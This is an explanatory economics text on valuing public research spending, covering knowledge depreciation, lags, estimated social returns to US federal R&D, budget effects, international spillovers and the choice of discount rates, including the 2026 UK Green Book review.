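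Their own estimate uses patent citations. If later inventors still cite a patent, its idea is presumably still useful, so the rate at which new citations decline roughly measures how quickly ideas become obsolete. They estimated how many new citations a patent receives at each age, adjusting for year-to-year changes in how much inventors cite. New citations peak about four years after the application and then fall by around 6 percent a year.

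They then added citations to the patents that cite the original, to capture work that builds on it indirectly. The peak moved to about 11 years, and the decline slowed to around 4 percent. Counting age from the patent's grant date gave similar results. When they also allowed for differences between patents filed in different years, the rate rose to about 12 percent. They used the average of the four estimates, about 7 percent.

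The assumed depreciation rate has a large effect on a benefit's value. If a benefit starts at B dollars a year and shrinks at a steady rate d, and the discount rate is r, its value on the day it starts is B / (r + d). Depreciation therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. With no depreciation, the value is B / r, as in the speed-up formula. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent and a benefit that starts at 1 dollar a year.

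| Yearly depreciation | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Value on the day it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | $33.33 |
| 4% | 67% | 45% | $14.29 |
| 7% | 50% | 25% | $10.00 |
| 12% | 30% | 9% | $6.67 |
| 16% | 20% | 4% | $5.26 |

Replacing 16 percent with 7 percent nearly doubles the value of the research, before anyone has changed an assumption about how good it was.

Seven percent is a reasonable working figure, but estimates from citations range from 4 to 12 percent, depending on statistical choices that experts could defend either way. Citations to an idea may also fall off before it is obsolete, because inventors stop citing it once everyone in the field takes it for granted. Many models of economic growth assume that knowledge, with rare exceptions, never depreciates. The zero row shows how much more the same research would be worth under that assumption.

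### What an average lag hides

Suppose half the benefits of a research programme arrive after 5 years and half after 25, so the average lag is 15 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, a dollar of benefit split this way has a present value of 67 cents, while a dollar that arrives in year 15 has a present value of 64 cents. At 7 percent, the figures are 45 and 36 cents. Using the average lag understates the programme's value, and the error grows with the discount rate. An appraiser who can estimate the spread of lags should discount the benefits at each lag separately.

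An average lag estimated from recent research is also likely to be too low. With only 20 years of data on the programme above, an analyst would miss the benefits in year 25 and calculate an average lag of 5 years. The same problem affects patents and papers, since a grant from 2007 has had much less time to earn a citation than one from 1980. Li, Azoulay and Sampat therefore counted, at each age, only the grants that had reached it. This creates a smaller problem, because the figures for 25-year-old grants come entirely from the earliest grants, which may differ from later ones in other ways. To address this, they ran a separate analysis that allowed for the year of each grant.

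Tracing patents back to the papers they cite has its own bias towards short lags. Scientists publish more papers now than they did decades ago, so an inventor has more recent papers to cite than old ones, even if old and new papers are equally useful. Some papers also go uncited for decades before anyone finds a use for them, and an average over existing citations mostly leaves those out.

Citations miss much of what researchers pass on in person. A student may learn in a laboratory how to keep a cell culture alive or which experiments are not worth trying, and use that knowledge for decades without citing the laboratory's work. Li, Azoulay and Sampat did not count links through training, and the study of a smaller NIH also left training out. The measured lag is therefore probably too short, because students start contributing years after the grant and continue throughout their careers.

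## Estimating the size of the return to research

One way to estimate the return to research is to compare what a single technology cost to develop with what it turned out to be worth. As Jones and Summers (2022) recount in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Griliches did this for hybrid corn in 1958 and found that each dollar of research had returned at least 7 dollars, even at a discount rate of 10 percent. Economists studied hybrid corn because it succeeded, and they rarely study failures, so an average of such cases probably overstates the return to research in general. But case studies also leave out technologies such as electricity, whose benefits are too widespread to add up, so the average could instead be too low.

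### The average return from three numbers

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimate the return to research for the US economy as a whole. Total research spending includes failures and duplicated work. Total income includes only net gains, so an invention that merely takes customers from a rival firm adds little to it.

If a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects, and nothing else raised income per person, it would reach every later level of income a year late. A year of research therefore brings all later growth forward by one year.

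The calculation needs three numbers. US income per person grows by about 1.8 percent a year in the long run, public and private research together cost about 2.7 percent of national income, and the discount rate is 5 percent. For every 100 dollars of income, the country spends 2.70 dollars on research and is 1.80 dollars richer in every later year. A permanent 1.80 dollars a year has a present value of 1.80 / 0.05, or 36 dollars. Dividing 36 by 2.70 gives a benefit-cost ratio of 13.3. In general:

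benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of income that goes to research. The yearly gain grows with the economy, but so does the research spending that a pause would postpone, and the two effects cancel.

The yearly return is the discount rate at which the ratio equals 1, which is r = g / (x / y) = 0.018 / 0.027, or 67 percent. This return does not depend on the choice of discount rate, but the ratio does. The ratio is 33 at a discount rate of 2 percent and 9.5 at 7 percent.

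The formula treats each gain as permanent, although inventions go out of use. Jones and Summers give the example of a program that makes workers more productive until a better one replaces it. The second program's gain adds to the first one's, so the first gain remains part of the total. This is why the formula has no term for knowledge depreciation.

The most important assumption is that research causes all growth in income per person. If other things also cause growth, the formula overstates the return to research.

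### What delays, capital costs and free ideas do to the ratio

Jones and Summers test their result by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit-cost ratio | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | 9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | 4.9 | 11% |
| Research gets credit for two-thirds of growth | 8.9 | 44% |
| Costs include net private investment | 5.3 | 27% |
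| Costs include all investment that raises capital per worker | 4.0 | 20% |

The 6.5-year delay is an average weighted by spending. About 63 percent of US research spending goes to developing products, 20 percent to applied research and 17 percent to basic research. Jones and Summers assume lags of 3, 6 and 20 years, respectively.

A delay reduces the yearly return much more than the ratio. At a discount rate of 67 percent, a dollar due in 6.5 years has a present value of less than 4 cents, so even a short delay makes a return that high impossible. A yearly return therefore means little unless the assumed delay is stated with it. The ratios in the two delay rows are conservative, because Jones and Summers discount the years of delay at a higher rate than the benefits. At 5 percent throughout, a 20-year delay would leave a ratio of about 7.0.

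The next three rows allow for capital. A better chip design is useless until somebody builds the chips. In the standard model of growth, about a third of the rise in income per person comes from giving each worker more capital, and research gets credit for the rest. If new ideas only work when built into new equipment, however, the calculation should also include the cost of that equipment. Net private investment has averaged 4.0 percent of national income since 1960, which raises the total cost from 2.7 to 6.7 percent. A broader measure of investment raises it to 9.0 percent. The ratio of 4.0 is then the return on research and equipment together, and it cannot be used to separate their contributions.

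Other costs change the result less. Counting all venture capital as research spending lowers the ratio from 13.3 to about 12. European firms report that research makes up 55 percent of their innovation spending. Counting the other 45 percent would lower the ratio to about 7.3, but most of that spending is on equipment, which the capital rows already cover.

Some growth may come from ideas that cost nothing. Economists have long cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose without any apparent investment. If half of all growth came this way, every ratio in the table would halve, and the lowest would be 2.0. Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get an average return below 4 dollars per dollar, but this depends on crediting research and investment with nearly all growth.

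Several corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics probably overstate inflation, and so understate growth, because they have trouble measuring new and improved products. An overstatement of 0.65 percentage points a year would raise the baseline ratio to 18.1. National income also leaves out most of the value of living longer, and a large share of research is medical. If medical research is 20 percent of the total and all its benefits are missing from national income, the ratio for the remaining research is 16.7.

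### The next dollar and the average dollar

A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar. It could be well below the average return if the best projects already have funding.

Jones and Summers estimate it with a growth model that has two uncertain quantities. The first, σ, is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The second, θ, is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones. The marginal ratio is:

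average ratio × σ / (1 + (σ − θ) × g / r)

The model also has to match actual past growth, which links σ and θ. If research effort grows by 2 percent a year, σ must equal 0.9 × (1 − θ).

| θ | σ | Marginal benefit-cost ratio | Marginal yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 10.8 | 87% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 6.1 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 16% |

In the last row, doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by only 17 percent, but an extra dollar spent on research still returns $3.70 because each discovery makes later ones much easier. Nobody has good evidence on which row is right, and none of these ratios accounts for delays or capital costs.

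Marginal and average returns should also be similar if funders can't tell in advance which projects will succeed, because the proposals they narrowly reject should then be nearly as good as the ones they accept. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm in which the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost unrelated to later returns. Scientific reviewers seem to do somewhat better. Campbell and colleagues point to evidence that grants with better review scores have better results, though they note that results are often hard to predict.

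### Evidence from postwar research budgets

The calculation for the whole economy gives the value of research on the assumption that it caused growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate how much growth it did cause, in a study of US research budgets published in the *American Economic Review* in November 2026. They followed the research budgets of the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the NSF. They counted a change as large if it raised an agency's research budget by at least 5 percent after inflation or cut it by at least 2.5 percent.

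Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded funding changes they judged to be responses to the economy, including the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus, energy research funding after the 1970s oil shocks and the cuts early in the Reagan administration. Most of the other changes had long-run aims, such as landing on the moon or President Nixon's "war on cancer".

Congress may still spend more when a promising technology is already on its way. To reduce this risk, they also took account of earlier productivity, existing research and the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors expect a breakthrough. These factors cannot cover everything, but adding the excluded budget changes back in hardly alters the result, which suggests that reactions to recessions and inflation, at least, were not distorting it.

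One study measures research as a stock of capital, meaning all past research spending minus depreciation. It estimates that when a rise in nondefense funding increases the government's total stock by 1 percent, business productivity is eventually about 0.2 percent higher. Some of that gain comes from the extra state and local infrastructure that follows. Subtracting the infrastructure's likely effect, based on other economists' estimates, leaves a gain of about 0.11 percent.

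The government's research capital is worth about 6 percent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 percent costs about 0.06 percent of GDP. If that raises output by 0.11 percent of GDP a year, the yearly gain is a little over 180 percent of the cost. A more direct method gives 171 percent, and the estimates that Fieldhouse and Mertens consider reliable range from 140 to 210 percent. In their December 2023 draft, the range was 150 to 300 percent.

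These returns are gross, meaning they do not subtract depreciation. At the standard depreciation rate of 16 percent a year, a gross return of 171 percent is a net return of 155 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens also convert the return to a present value. Keeping one extra dollar of research capital in place forever costs 1 dollar now and 16 cents a year to replace what depreciates. At a 7 percent discount rate, the total cost is 3.29 dollars, and the benefits of 1.71 dollars a year are worth 24.43 dollars, or 7.43 times the cost.

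An appraiser who prefers a lower depreciation rate cannot simply substitute it into that calculation. If knowledge depreciates more slowly, past spending has left a larger stock of it, and the same growth in output implies a different return on each dollar of that stock.

Fieldhouse and Mertens check their result against the 67 percent return that Jones and Summers calculated for all US research. If defense research returns nothing and nondefense research returns 171 percent, private research must return about 56 percent for the average to be 67. A 2013 study of US firms found a return of 55 percent. The match is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that defense research returns nothing, and the evidence is too imprecise to show whether the effect of defense research is positive or negative. Public research may return more than private research because more of it is basic. Basic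 research receives about 34 percent of federal nondefense research spending, compared with 6 percent of private research spending.

### A fifth of productivity growth since the war

If these estimates are right, government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in US business productivity since the Second World War. The table uses a middle estimate for the effect of infrastructure.

| Period | Productivity growth (% a year) | Percentage points from government research | Percentage points from infrastructure |
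|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Productivity growth fell by a full percentage point after the 1960s, and slower growth in government research explains about 0.23 points of that. The calculation assumes that infrastructure was equally productive throughout, but the economist John Fernald argued in an earlier study that building the interstate highways gave productivity a large boost that could not be repeated. If so, the table overstates research's contribution in the first period. The table also attributes no growth to defense research, although military research during the war may have contributed to the fast growth of the 1950s.

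### How much depends on NASA

The largest budget changes in the data are NASA's, mostly from the space race. But in 2024 NASA accounted for only about 13 percent of federal nondefense research spending, while the NIH accounted for about half. The estimated return might therefore be a poor guide to the return on medical research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated the analysis without the changes in NASA's budget. The estimated return fell only from 171 to 160 percent, but the estimate became less precise, with the 95 percent confidence interval widening from 107–222 percent to 62–401 percent. Changes in NASA's budget alone led to a similar but later rise in productivity.

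Two other tests went less well. When they left out NASA and estimated separate returns for defense and nondefense research, the estimate was 684 percent, with an interval so wide that they call it unreliable. When they removed five years of data at a time, the results held up except without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the evidence for any effect became marginal.

Including NASA does not seem to explain the high estimated return, but it provides much of the estimate's precision. Without NASA, the data still point to a large return, but its size is very uncertain. They also cannot show whether a dollar for the NIH returns more or less than a dollar for the NSF.

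### An extra 30 billion dollars a year

Campbell and colleagues at the Congressional Budget Office used this evidence and two methods to estimate how much GDP would rise if the government spent an extra 30 billion dollars a year on nondefense research, an increase of about a third.

The first treats research as a stock of capital. The extra money adds to the stock, which raises productivity by amounts based mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens's results. If the government borrows the money, each federal dollar adds 5.15 dollars to GDP over 30 years.

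The second method divides each research dollar by what it buys. About 54 cents pays for people and 46 cents for equipment, buildings and other costs. The 46 cents earns the same return as ordinary investment. For the 54 cents, the office estimates how many more researchers and doctorates the funding produces and how much each one adds to productivity. The productivity estimate comes mainly from a study of inventors who moved between countries. Most researchers never file a patent, so Campbell and colleagues halve the effect for those who don't, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence for any particular adjustment. This method gives a return of 1.98 dollars per federal dollar.

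The law requires the office to give a single estimate, so it takes the average, 3.57 dollars. The two methods are not fully independent, because the second also relies on Fieldhouse and Mertens for the number of extra researchers and doctorates. Stopping in 2056 also lowers the second method's estimate more, because in its model the extra training raises productivity permanently.

Most of the gain comes after the first ten years. Over those ten years, each borrowed dollar adds only 48 cents to GDP, so an appraiser using a ten-year horizon would reject the policy. If Congress instead cuts spending that is not investment, the gain is 35 cents over ten years and $3.82 over 30. Borrowing does better at first because it increases total demand for goods and services, but worse later because it raises interest rates, which discourages private investment.

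### How a 171 percent return becomes 3.57 dollars

A return above 100 percent a year is the yearly gain from a dollar of research capital once that capital is productive, so it does not mean that the money comes back within a year of being spent. In the budget office's first method, the gain from each year's spending takes about 15 years to peak. At a 7 percent discount rate, a dollar due in 15 years is worth 36 cents today. If the benefits started ten years later and nothing else changed, Fieldhouse and Mertens's ratio of 7.43 would fall to about 3.78.

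The budget office also counts benefits only up to 2056, so money spent in 2036 has 20 years to pay off. It discounts the GDP gains at 7 percent but the spending at the Treasury's lower borrowing rates, which makes the ratio smaller than a single rate would. Then it averages the result with the much lower figure from the second method.

The 3.57 dollars is not quite a benefit-cost ratio either. Some of the extra GDP comes from companies investing more and people working longer hours, and the figure does not subtract the costs of either. But it also leaves out most of the value of better health and all of the gains in other countries.

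### What the government gets back

GDP goes mostly to workers and companies, so a policy can raise it by more than it costs and still leave the government with more debt. Campbell and colleagues estimate the effect on federal deficits, in present value, for each dollar of research spending:

| Effect per federal dollar | Borrowed, 10 years | Borrowed, 30 years | Offset by other cuts, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
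| Added to GDP | $0.48 | $3.57 | $3.82 |
| Added to deficits before interest | $0.94 | $0.65 | −$0.37 |
| Added to interest costs | $0.34 | $1.67 | $0.48 |
| Added to total deficits | $1.28 | $2.32 | $0.11 |

Over 30 years, a dollar borrowed for research adds 65 cents to deficits before interest, because the stronger economy returns 35 cents to the budget. Interest adds another $1.67. Much of that interest is on debt the government already has, since faster growth and more borrowing push up interest rates and the government pays the higher rates as it refinances. If Congress instead cuts other spending to pay for the research, the budget gains 37 cents before interest and loses 48 cents to interest, for a net cost of 11 cents.

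Fieldhouse and Mertens are more optimistic than the budget office about the effect on the budget. They calculate that nondefense research pays for itself in the long run if the government collects at least 9 cents in tax for each extra dollar of GDP, and it has historically collected far more. Their calculation compares the yearly tax revenue from a dollar of research capital with the 16 cents a year it costs to maintain. It leaves out the years before research raises GDP and the effect of higher interest rates on existing debt, which are the main reasons the budget office's estimate is less favourable.

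The Treasury has to fund the 2.32 dollars, but most of it is not a cost to society. Interest payments move money from taxpayers to government bondholders, some of whom live abroad. An appraisal of social return should not subtract these payments from the 3.57 dollars, which already accounts for the private investment that higher interest rates discourage.

### Gains in other countries

Knowledge also spreads abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) examines how productivity in 69 other countries responded to changes in US research budgets between 1980 and 2019. After a funding increase worth 1 percent of the federal research stock, foreign productivity rose gradually and was about 1 percent higher after 12 years. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.2 percent for the United States. Funding increases tend to continue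 for several years, so an increase of this size can eventually raise the research stock by more than 1 percent.

The gains were largest outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Productivity there rose by up to 1.8 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in OECD countries other than the United States. This is surprising if a country needs its own scientists to use foreign discoveries. De Souza and colleagues think that poorer countries benefit by importing better machinery, medicines and software, and by adopting new technology without first replacing an older version, as when people bought mobile phones in places with few landlines.

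Other countries could also have cut their own research and relied on the American work, which would have reduced the total gain. De Souza and colleagues found instead that private and university research abroad rose slightly, but they lacked the data to check countries outside the OECD, where the productivity gains were largest.

De Souza and colleagues calculate that the worldwide return to US public nondefense research is about twice the return to the United States alone. If that ratio applied to the budget office's 3.57 dollars, the worldwide gain would be about 7 dollars. They describe this as a rough calculation, and 40 years of data contain few separate 12-year periods. A new technology that raised productivity everywhere might also have led Congress to spend more on research. The researchers use earlier economic data to try to account for this, but they cannot rule it out.

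Even so, the choice of whose benefits to count could halve or double a ratio. Officials who count only benefits to their own country, as in the UK, would leave out roughly half the gain if their country's research spreads as widely as America's. Jones and Summers's average for the United States leaves out the benefits of American research to other countries, but it also counts all US growth as a return to American research, although some of that growth came from discoveries made abroad.

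### Questions to ask about a quoted return

The main estimates differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Which dollar | Whose gain | Depreciation | Which research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% a year | The average dollar | United States | None, because gains are permanent | All US research, public and private |
| 171% a year | An extra dollar, on average since 1948 | United States | Not subtracted; 155% after it | Federal nondefense research, with NASA prominent |
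| $3.57 over 30 years | An extra dollar, up to a third above current spending | United States | 7% a year in the first method | Federal nondefense research in recent proportions |

*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates that productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher after seven years or more if Congress provided all the research funding it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In the best year, the nondefense funding alone would raise output by over 40 billion dollars, which is more than the law's research provisions would cost over a decade.

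The estimate is for extra spending, which is what Congress has to decide on. But it covers only the United States, and it compares the undiscounted gain in the best year with ten years of costs. If the best year were ten years away, 40 billion dollars would have a present value of about 20 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. There would also be gains in other years, so the total could be much larger, but an appraiser would need figures for every year to calculate it. Congress must also appropriate the money it authorises. If it appropriates only half, the costs and gains should both fall by about half, leaving the ratio about the same.

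These figures average the few projects that changed an industry with the many that led nowhere, so an applicant cannot assume that one laboratory will earn the 171 percent return that federal research earned as a whole. An appraiser can use the average as a starting point for a broad programme and then adjust it for the field, the likely lag and the chance that someone else would have done the work.

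## Choosing a discount rate

Two analysts who agree on every fact about a project can still disagree about whether to fund it if they use different discount rates. The table shows the present value of 100 dollars due in 10 to 100 years.

| Years until the benefit | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $82 | $74 | $71 | $51 |
| 30 | $55 | $41 | $36 | $13 |
| 60 | $30 | $17 | $13 | $2 |
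| 100 | $14 | $5 | $3 | $0.12 |

The British or American government has used each of these four rates since 2023. A project that costs 30 dollars today and returns 100 dollars in year 30 passes a cost-benefit test at the three lower rates and fails at 7 percent.

Economists justify a public discount rate in two ways. Social time preference is how much less society values a benefit because it comes later. Social opportunity cost is the return the money would have earned if the government had left it in private hands.

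### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, asked in "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928) how much of its income a country should save. Economists estimate social time preference with a formula that follows from his work:

r = δ + μ × g

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which welfare counts for less just because it comes later. The variable g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The last term, μ (mu), measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If μ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound, and if μ is 1.25, they get 42 percent as much.

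Suppose consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, so that people in 30 years consume 56 percent more than people do now. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound will do them as much good as 57 pence does today. If δ is 0.5 percent, that falls to 49 pence. The formula gives a discount rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2.4 percent, and a pound discounted at that rate for 30 years is also worth 49 pence.

If people were going to be poorer in the future, consumption growth (g) would be negative and the discount rate could fall below zero, because an extra pound would be worth more to them than it is to people today.

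Growth is the easiest of the three to estimate. For μ, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by the British Treasury, puts the likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5. The Treasury was already using a similar number, 1.3, to decide how much more a pound is worth to a poor household than to a rich one. The review recommends 1.25 for both purposes, which means a pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone on half the income. A government that weights households this way should apply the same weighting when it compares a poorer present with a richer future.

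### Whether welfare counts for less because it is later

Ramsey set δ to zero, calling it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended the same view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. If the glass wounds a child a hundred years later, Parfit argued, the injury is as bad as if it had happened the next day. He accepted that distant benefits are often less certain and that later people may be richer. But he thought analysts should allow for those facts directly, because neither changes by a fixed percentage every year.

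Discounting welfare itself also gives strange results over long periods. At 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now.

The dispute became practical with the Stern Review (2006), a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern set δ at only 0.1 percent, to reflect the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. William Nordhaus, an economist who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, used 1.5 percent.

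| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate | Present value of $100 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.47 |

At Stern's discount rate, damage a century away counted about 50 times as much as it did at Nordhaus's. This is much of the reason Stern recommended deep, early cuts in emissions while Nordhaus recommended starting slowly.

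Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn and accept when they save. He also applied Stern's figures to a hypothetical flaw in the climate that would reduce world consumption by 0.1 percent every year from 2200, forever. By those figures, people today should be willing to give up 56 percent of a year's consumption to remove it.

That result is easy to check. When μ is 1, growth doesn't affect the sum, because richer people lose more dollars but each dollar matters proportionally less to them. A yearly loss of 0.1 percent for ever, discounted at 0.1 percent, adds up to a welfare loss of 1, valued at the date it begins. Discounting that loss over nearly two centuries reduces it only to 0.82. Giving up 56 percent of one year's consumption reduces welfare by the same amount, since −ln(1 − 0.56) is also 0.82.

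The economist Partha Dasgupta raised a related objection, that Stern's δ and μ call for an implausible amount of saving. In a simple economy where capital earns 4 percent and nothing else raises income, they imply that people should save 97.5 percent of their income.

Parfit had already answered arguments of this kind. There may be a limit to how much one generation owes later ones, but that does not make later people's welfare matter less. Market returns are also weak evidence on the ethical question, because they mostly reflect how people trade off their own present against their own future, and people born in 2200 do not take part in today's markets.

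Both objections depend on μ as well as δ. Stern's rate and Nordhaus's differ by 4.1 points, but pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of them, and the rest comes from growth and μ. When Nordhaus reran his climate model with Stern's δ and raised μ to 3, he got much the same policy recommendation as before. Someone can agree with Ramsey about δ and still arrive at a fairly high discount rate if they expect later people to be richer.

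Freeman and Groom treat 0 and 0.5 percent as the two defensible values of δ for the UK. They kept the existing 0.5 percent largely on expert opinion, because there are few good measurements of what the public prefers. For most projects the choice matters less than the debate suggests. Compared with a δ of 0, a δ of 0.5 percent reduces the present value of a benefit in year 30 by 14 percent and one in year 100 by 39 percent.

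### The return on other uses of the money

People can support discounting at the social opportunity cost without caring less about the future. Suppose a government can spend 100 pounds on a project that returns 300 pounds in year 30. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit has a present value of 124 pounds, so the project passes. But if private investments earn 7 percent, the same 100 pounds would grow to 761 pounds by year 30. The people alive then would be 461 pounds better off without the project, so anyone who cares about them should turn it down.

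This argument is right when the money would otherwise have stayed invested for 30 years. But taxes come partly out of household spending, and a pound that a family would have spent on holidays would have earned no return by year 30. The 7 percent is also an average return on risky investments, so it includes the extra return investors demand for bearing risk.

An analyst can take account of both points by estimating how much private investment the project displaces, counting that part of the cost at the present value of its lost returns, and discounting everything at the time preference rate. A pound of private capital that would have paid 7 pence a year for ever has a present value of 2.33 pounds at 3 percent. If a fifth of the tax comes out of investment like that, the full cost of the 100-pound project is 80 + 20 × 2.33, or about 127 pounds. The project then narrowly fails, though it would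 pass if all the tax came out of consumption. The disagreement between the two methods is therefore partly a factual one about where the money comes from.

Britain has long used social time preference. Most of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed wanted to keep it, as did CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. The choice matters less than it did a few years ago, when the Bank of England's bond purchases and other temporary factors kept market rates very low. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds paid 1.7 to 2.2 percent a year above inflation, depending on their length. The Ramsey rule, with Freeman and Groom's updated figures, gives about 1.9 percent.

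### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Nobody knows what growth or market returns will be in a hundred years. In "Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for distant benefits.

Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent for ever, with even odds. It is tempting to average the two and use 4 percent. But an analyst wants the expected present value of the benefit, which means working out what a dollar is worth in each case and averaging those two amounts. With the exponential form of discounting from the speed-up formula, the average is:

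P(t) = ½ × exp(−0.01t) + ½ × exp(−0.07t)

The effective rate is the single rate that gives the same present value, −ln P(t) / t.

| Year | Value of $1 at 1% | Value of $1 at 7% | Average | Effective rate | Value of $1 at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5¢ | 49.7¢ | 70.1¢ | 3.6% | 67.0¢ |
| 30 | 74.1¢ | 12.2¢ | 43.2¢ | 2.8% | 30.1¢ |
| 100 | 36.8¢ | 0.1¢ | 18.4¢ | 1.7% | 1.8¢ |
| 200 | 13.5¢ | under 0.001¢ | 6.8¢ | 1.3% | 0.03¢ |

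By year 100, nearly all of the expected value comes from the 1 percent case, and the effective rate keeps falling towards 1 percent. An analyst who used 4 percent throughout would undervalue a benefit in year 100 by a factor of ten.

This works only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at 1 or 7 percent, the highs and lows would cancel out over time and the effective rate would stay close to 4 percent.

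The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that, instead of averaging present values, one could average what a dollar invested today grows to. After 100 years it is worth 2.72 dollars at 1 percent and 1,097 dollars at 7 percent. The average is about 550 dollars, which implies an effective rate of 6.3 percent, and that rate rises with time. Both methods seem reasonable, but they give opposite advice. Gollier and Weitzman later reconciled them. If investments return 7 percent for a century, people become very rich, so an extra dollar matters little to them. Once the analyst weights each outcome by how much a dollar matters in it, the two methods agree, and the rate falls over time if the uncertainty lasts.

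The argument does not determine how fast the rate should fall. In 2003 Britain introduced a falling schedule that economists had estimated from American interest rates, and many other governments followed. Freeman and Groom re-estimated it with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and brief to justify much of a fall, but that the possibility of permanently lower growth does justify one. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to slip from 1.5 to 1 percent a year over the next century, which would lower the Ramsey rate by about 0.6 percentage points when μ is 1.25. Their schedule falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and little after that.

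### The British review of 2026

The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom in December 2025, after a wider review of its appraisal rules turned up complaints about discounting. The existing rate of 3.5 percent came from a δ of 0.5 percent, a μ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, plus 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. The growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999.

They recommended 3 percent, made up of 2 percent for a certain benefit and 1 percent for risk. To get the 2 percent, they lowered assumed growth to 1.5 percent, in line with official forecasts and the past 50 years, and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 points for the chance of a rare economic disaster, because people who fear a collapse value a sure benefit more. That gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875 percent, which they rounded up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, their survey and the rates that other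 governments use.

The rounding matters much less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The discount rate is 0 percent if every input is at the low end of the range that Freeman and Groom consider plausible, and about 3.1 percent if every input is at the high end. A sure benefit of 100 pounds in year 30 could therefore be worth anywhere from 40 to 100 pounds today.

The 1 percent for risk replaces the old allowance for catastrophe, which was the same size but combined the chances of human extinction, individual death and obsolescence. The new allowance covers only the risk that a project does well when the economy does well and badly when it does badly. This risk remains even when a government spreads a project over millions of taxpayers, because a recession hits all of them at once. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's well-known argument that spreading lets a government ignore risk therefore works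 only for risks specific to a project, such as a bridge attracting less traffic than forecast. Freeman and Groom estimated the allowance at about 0.5 percent using a welfare model and 1.9 percent using financial markets. Survey answers were close to 1 percent.

Their proposed rates fall for later years, as the old ones did:

| Years from now | Rate before the review | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, projects that pay off in disasters |
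|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | 2.0%, falling later to 1.0% | No set rate | No set rate |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. To discount a benefit in year 60, an analyst uses 3 percent for the first 30 years and 2.5 percent for the next 30, which makes 100 pounds worth about 20 pounds today. Using 2.5 percent for all 60 years would give about 23 pounds. The same benefit was worth 15 pounds under the old schedule, and would be worth 47 pounds if it came from a project that pays off in disasters.

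The last column covers programmes such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. They bring little benefit in most years and a great deal when people are suffering. If a disaster cuts everyone's consumption by 20 percent, an extra pound does about 32 percent more good than usual when μ is 1.25. The lower rate is a rough way to allow for this, and departments would need the Treasury's agreement to use it.

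For the largest and longest projects, Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the set rates. Using a discount rate assumes that people will be about as rich with the project as without it. That is true of a bypass but may not be true of a programme that aims to change a whole region's growth rate, because the programme then changes how much an extra pound is worth to the people who receive it. Officials would instead forecast how well off people would be with and without the project, and compare total welfare directly. The same advice applies to cleaning up nuclear sites because, over 150 years, adding half a percentage point to the rate cuts a present value by more than half, and nobody can estimate the rate that closely.

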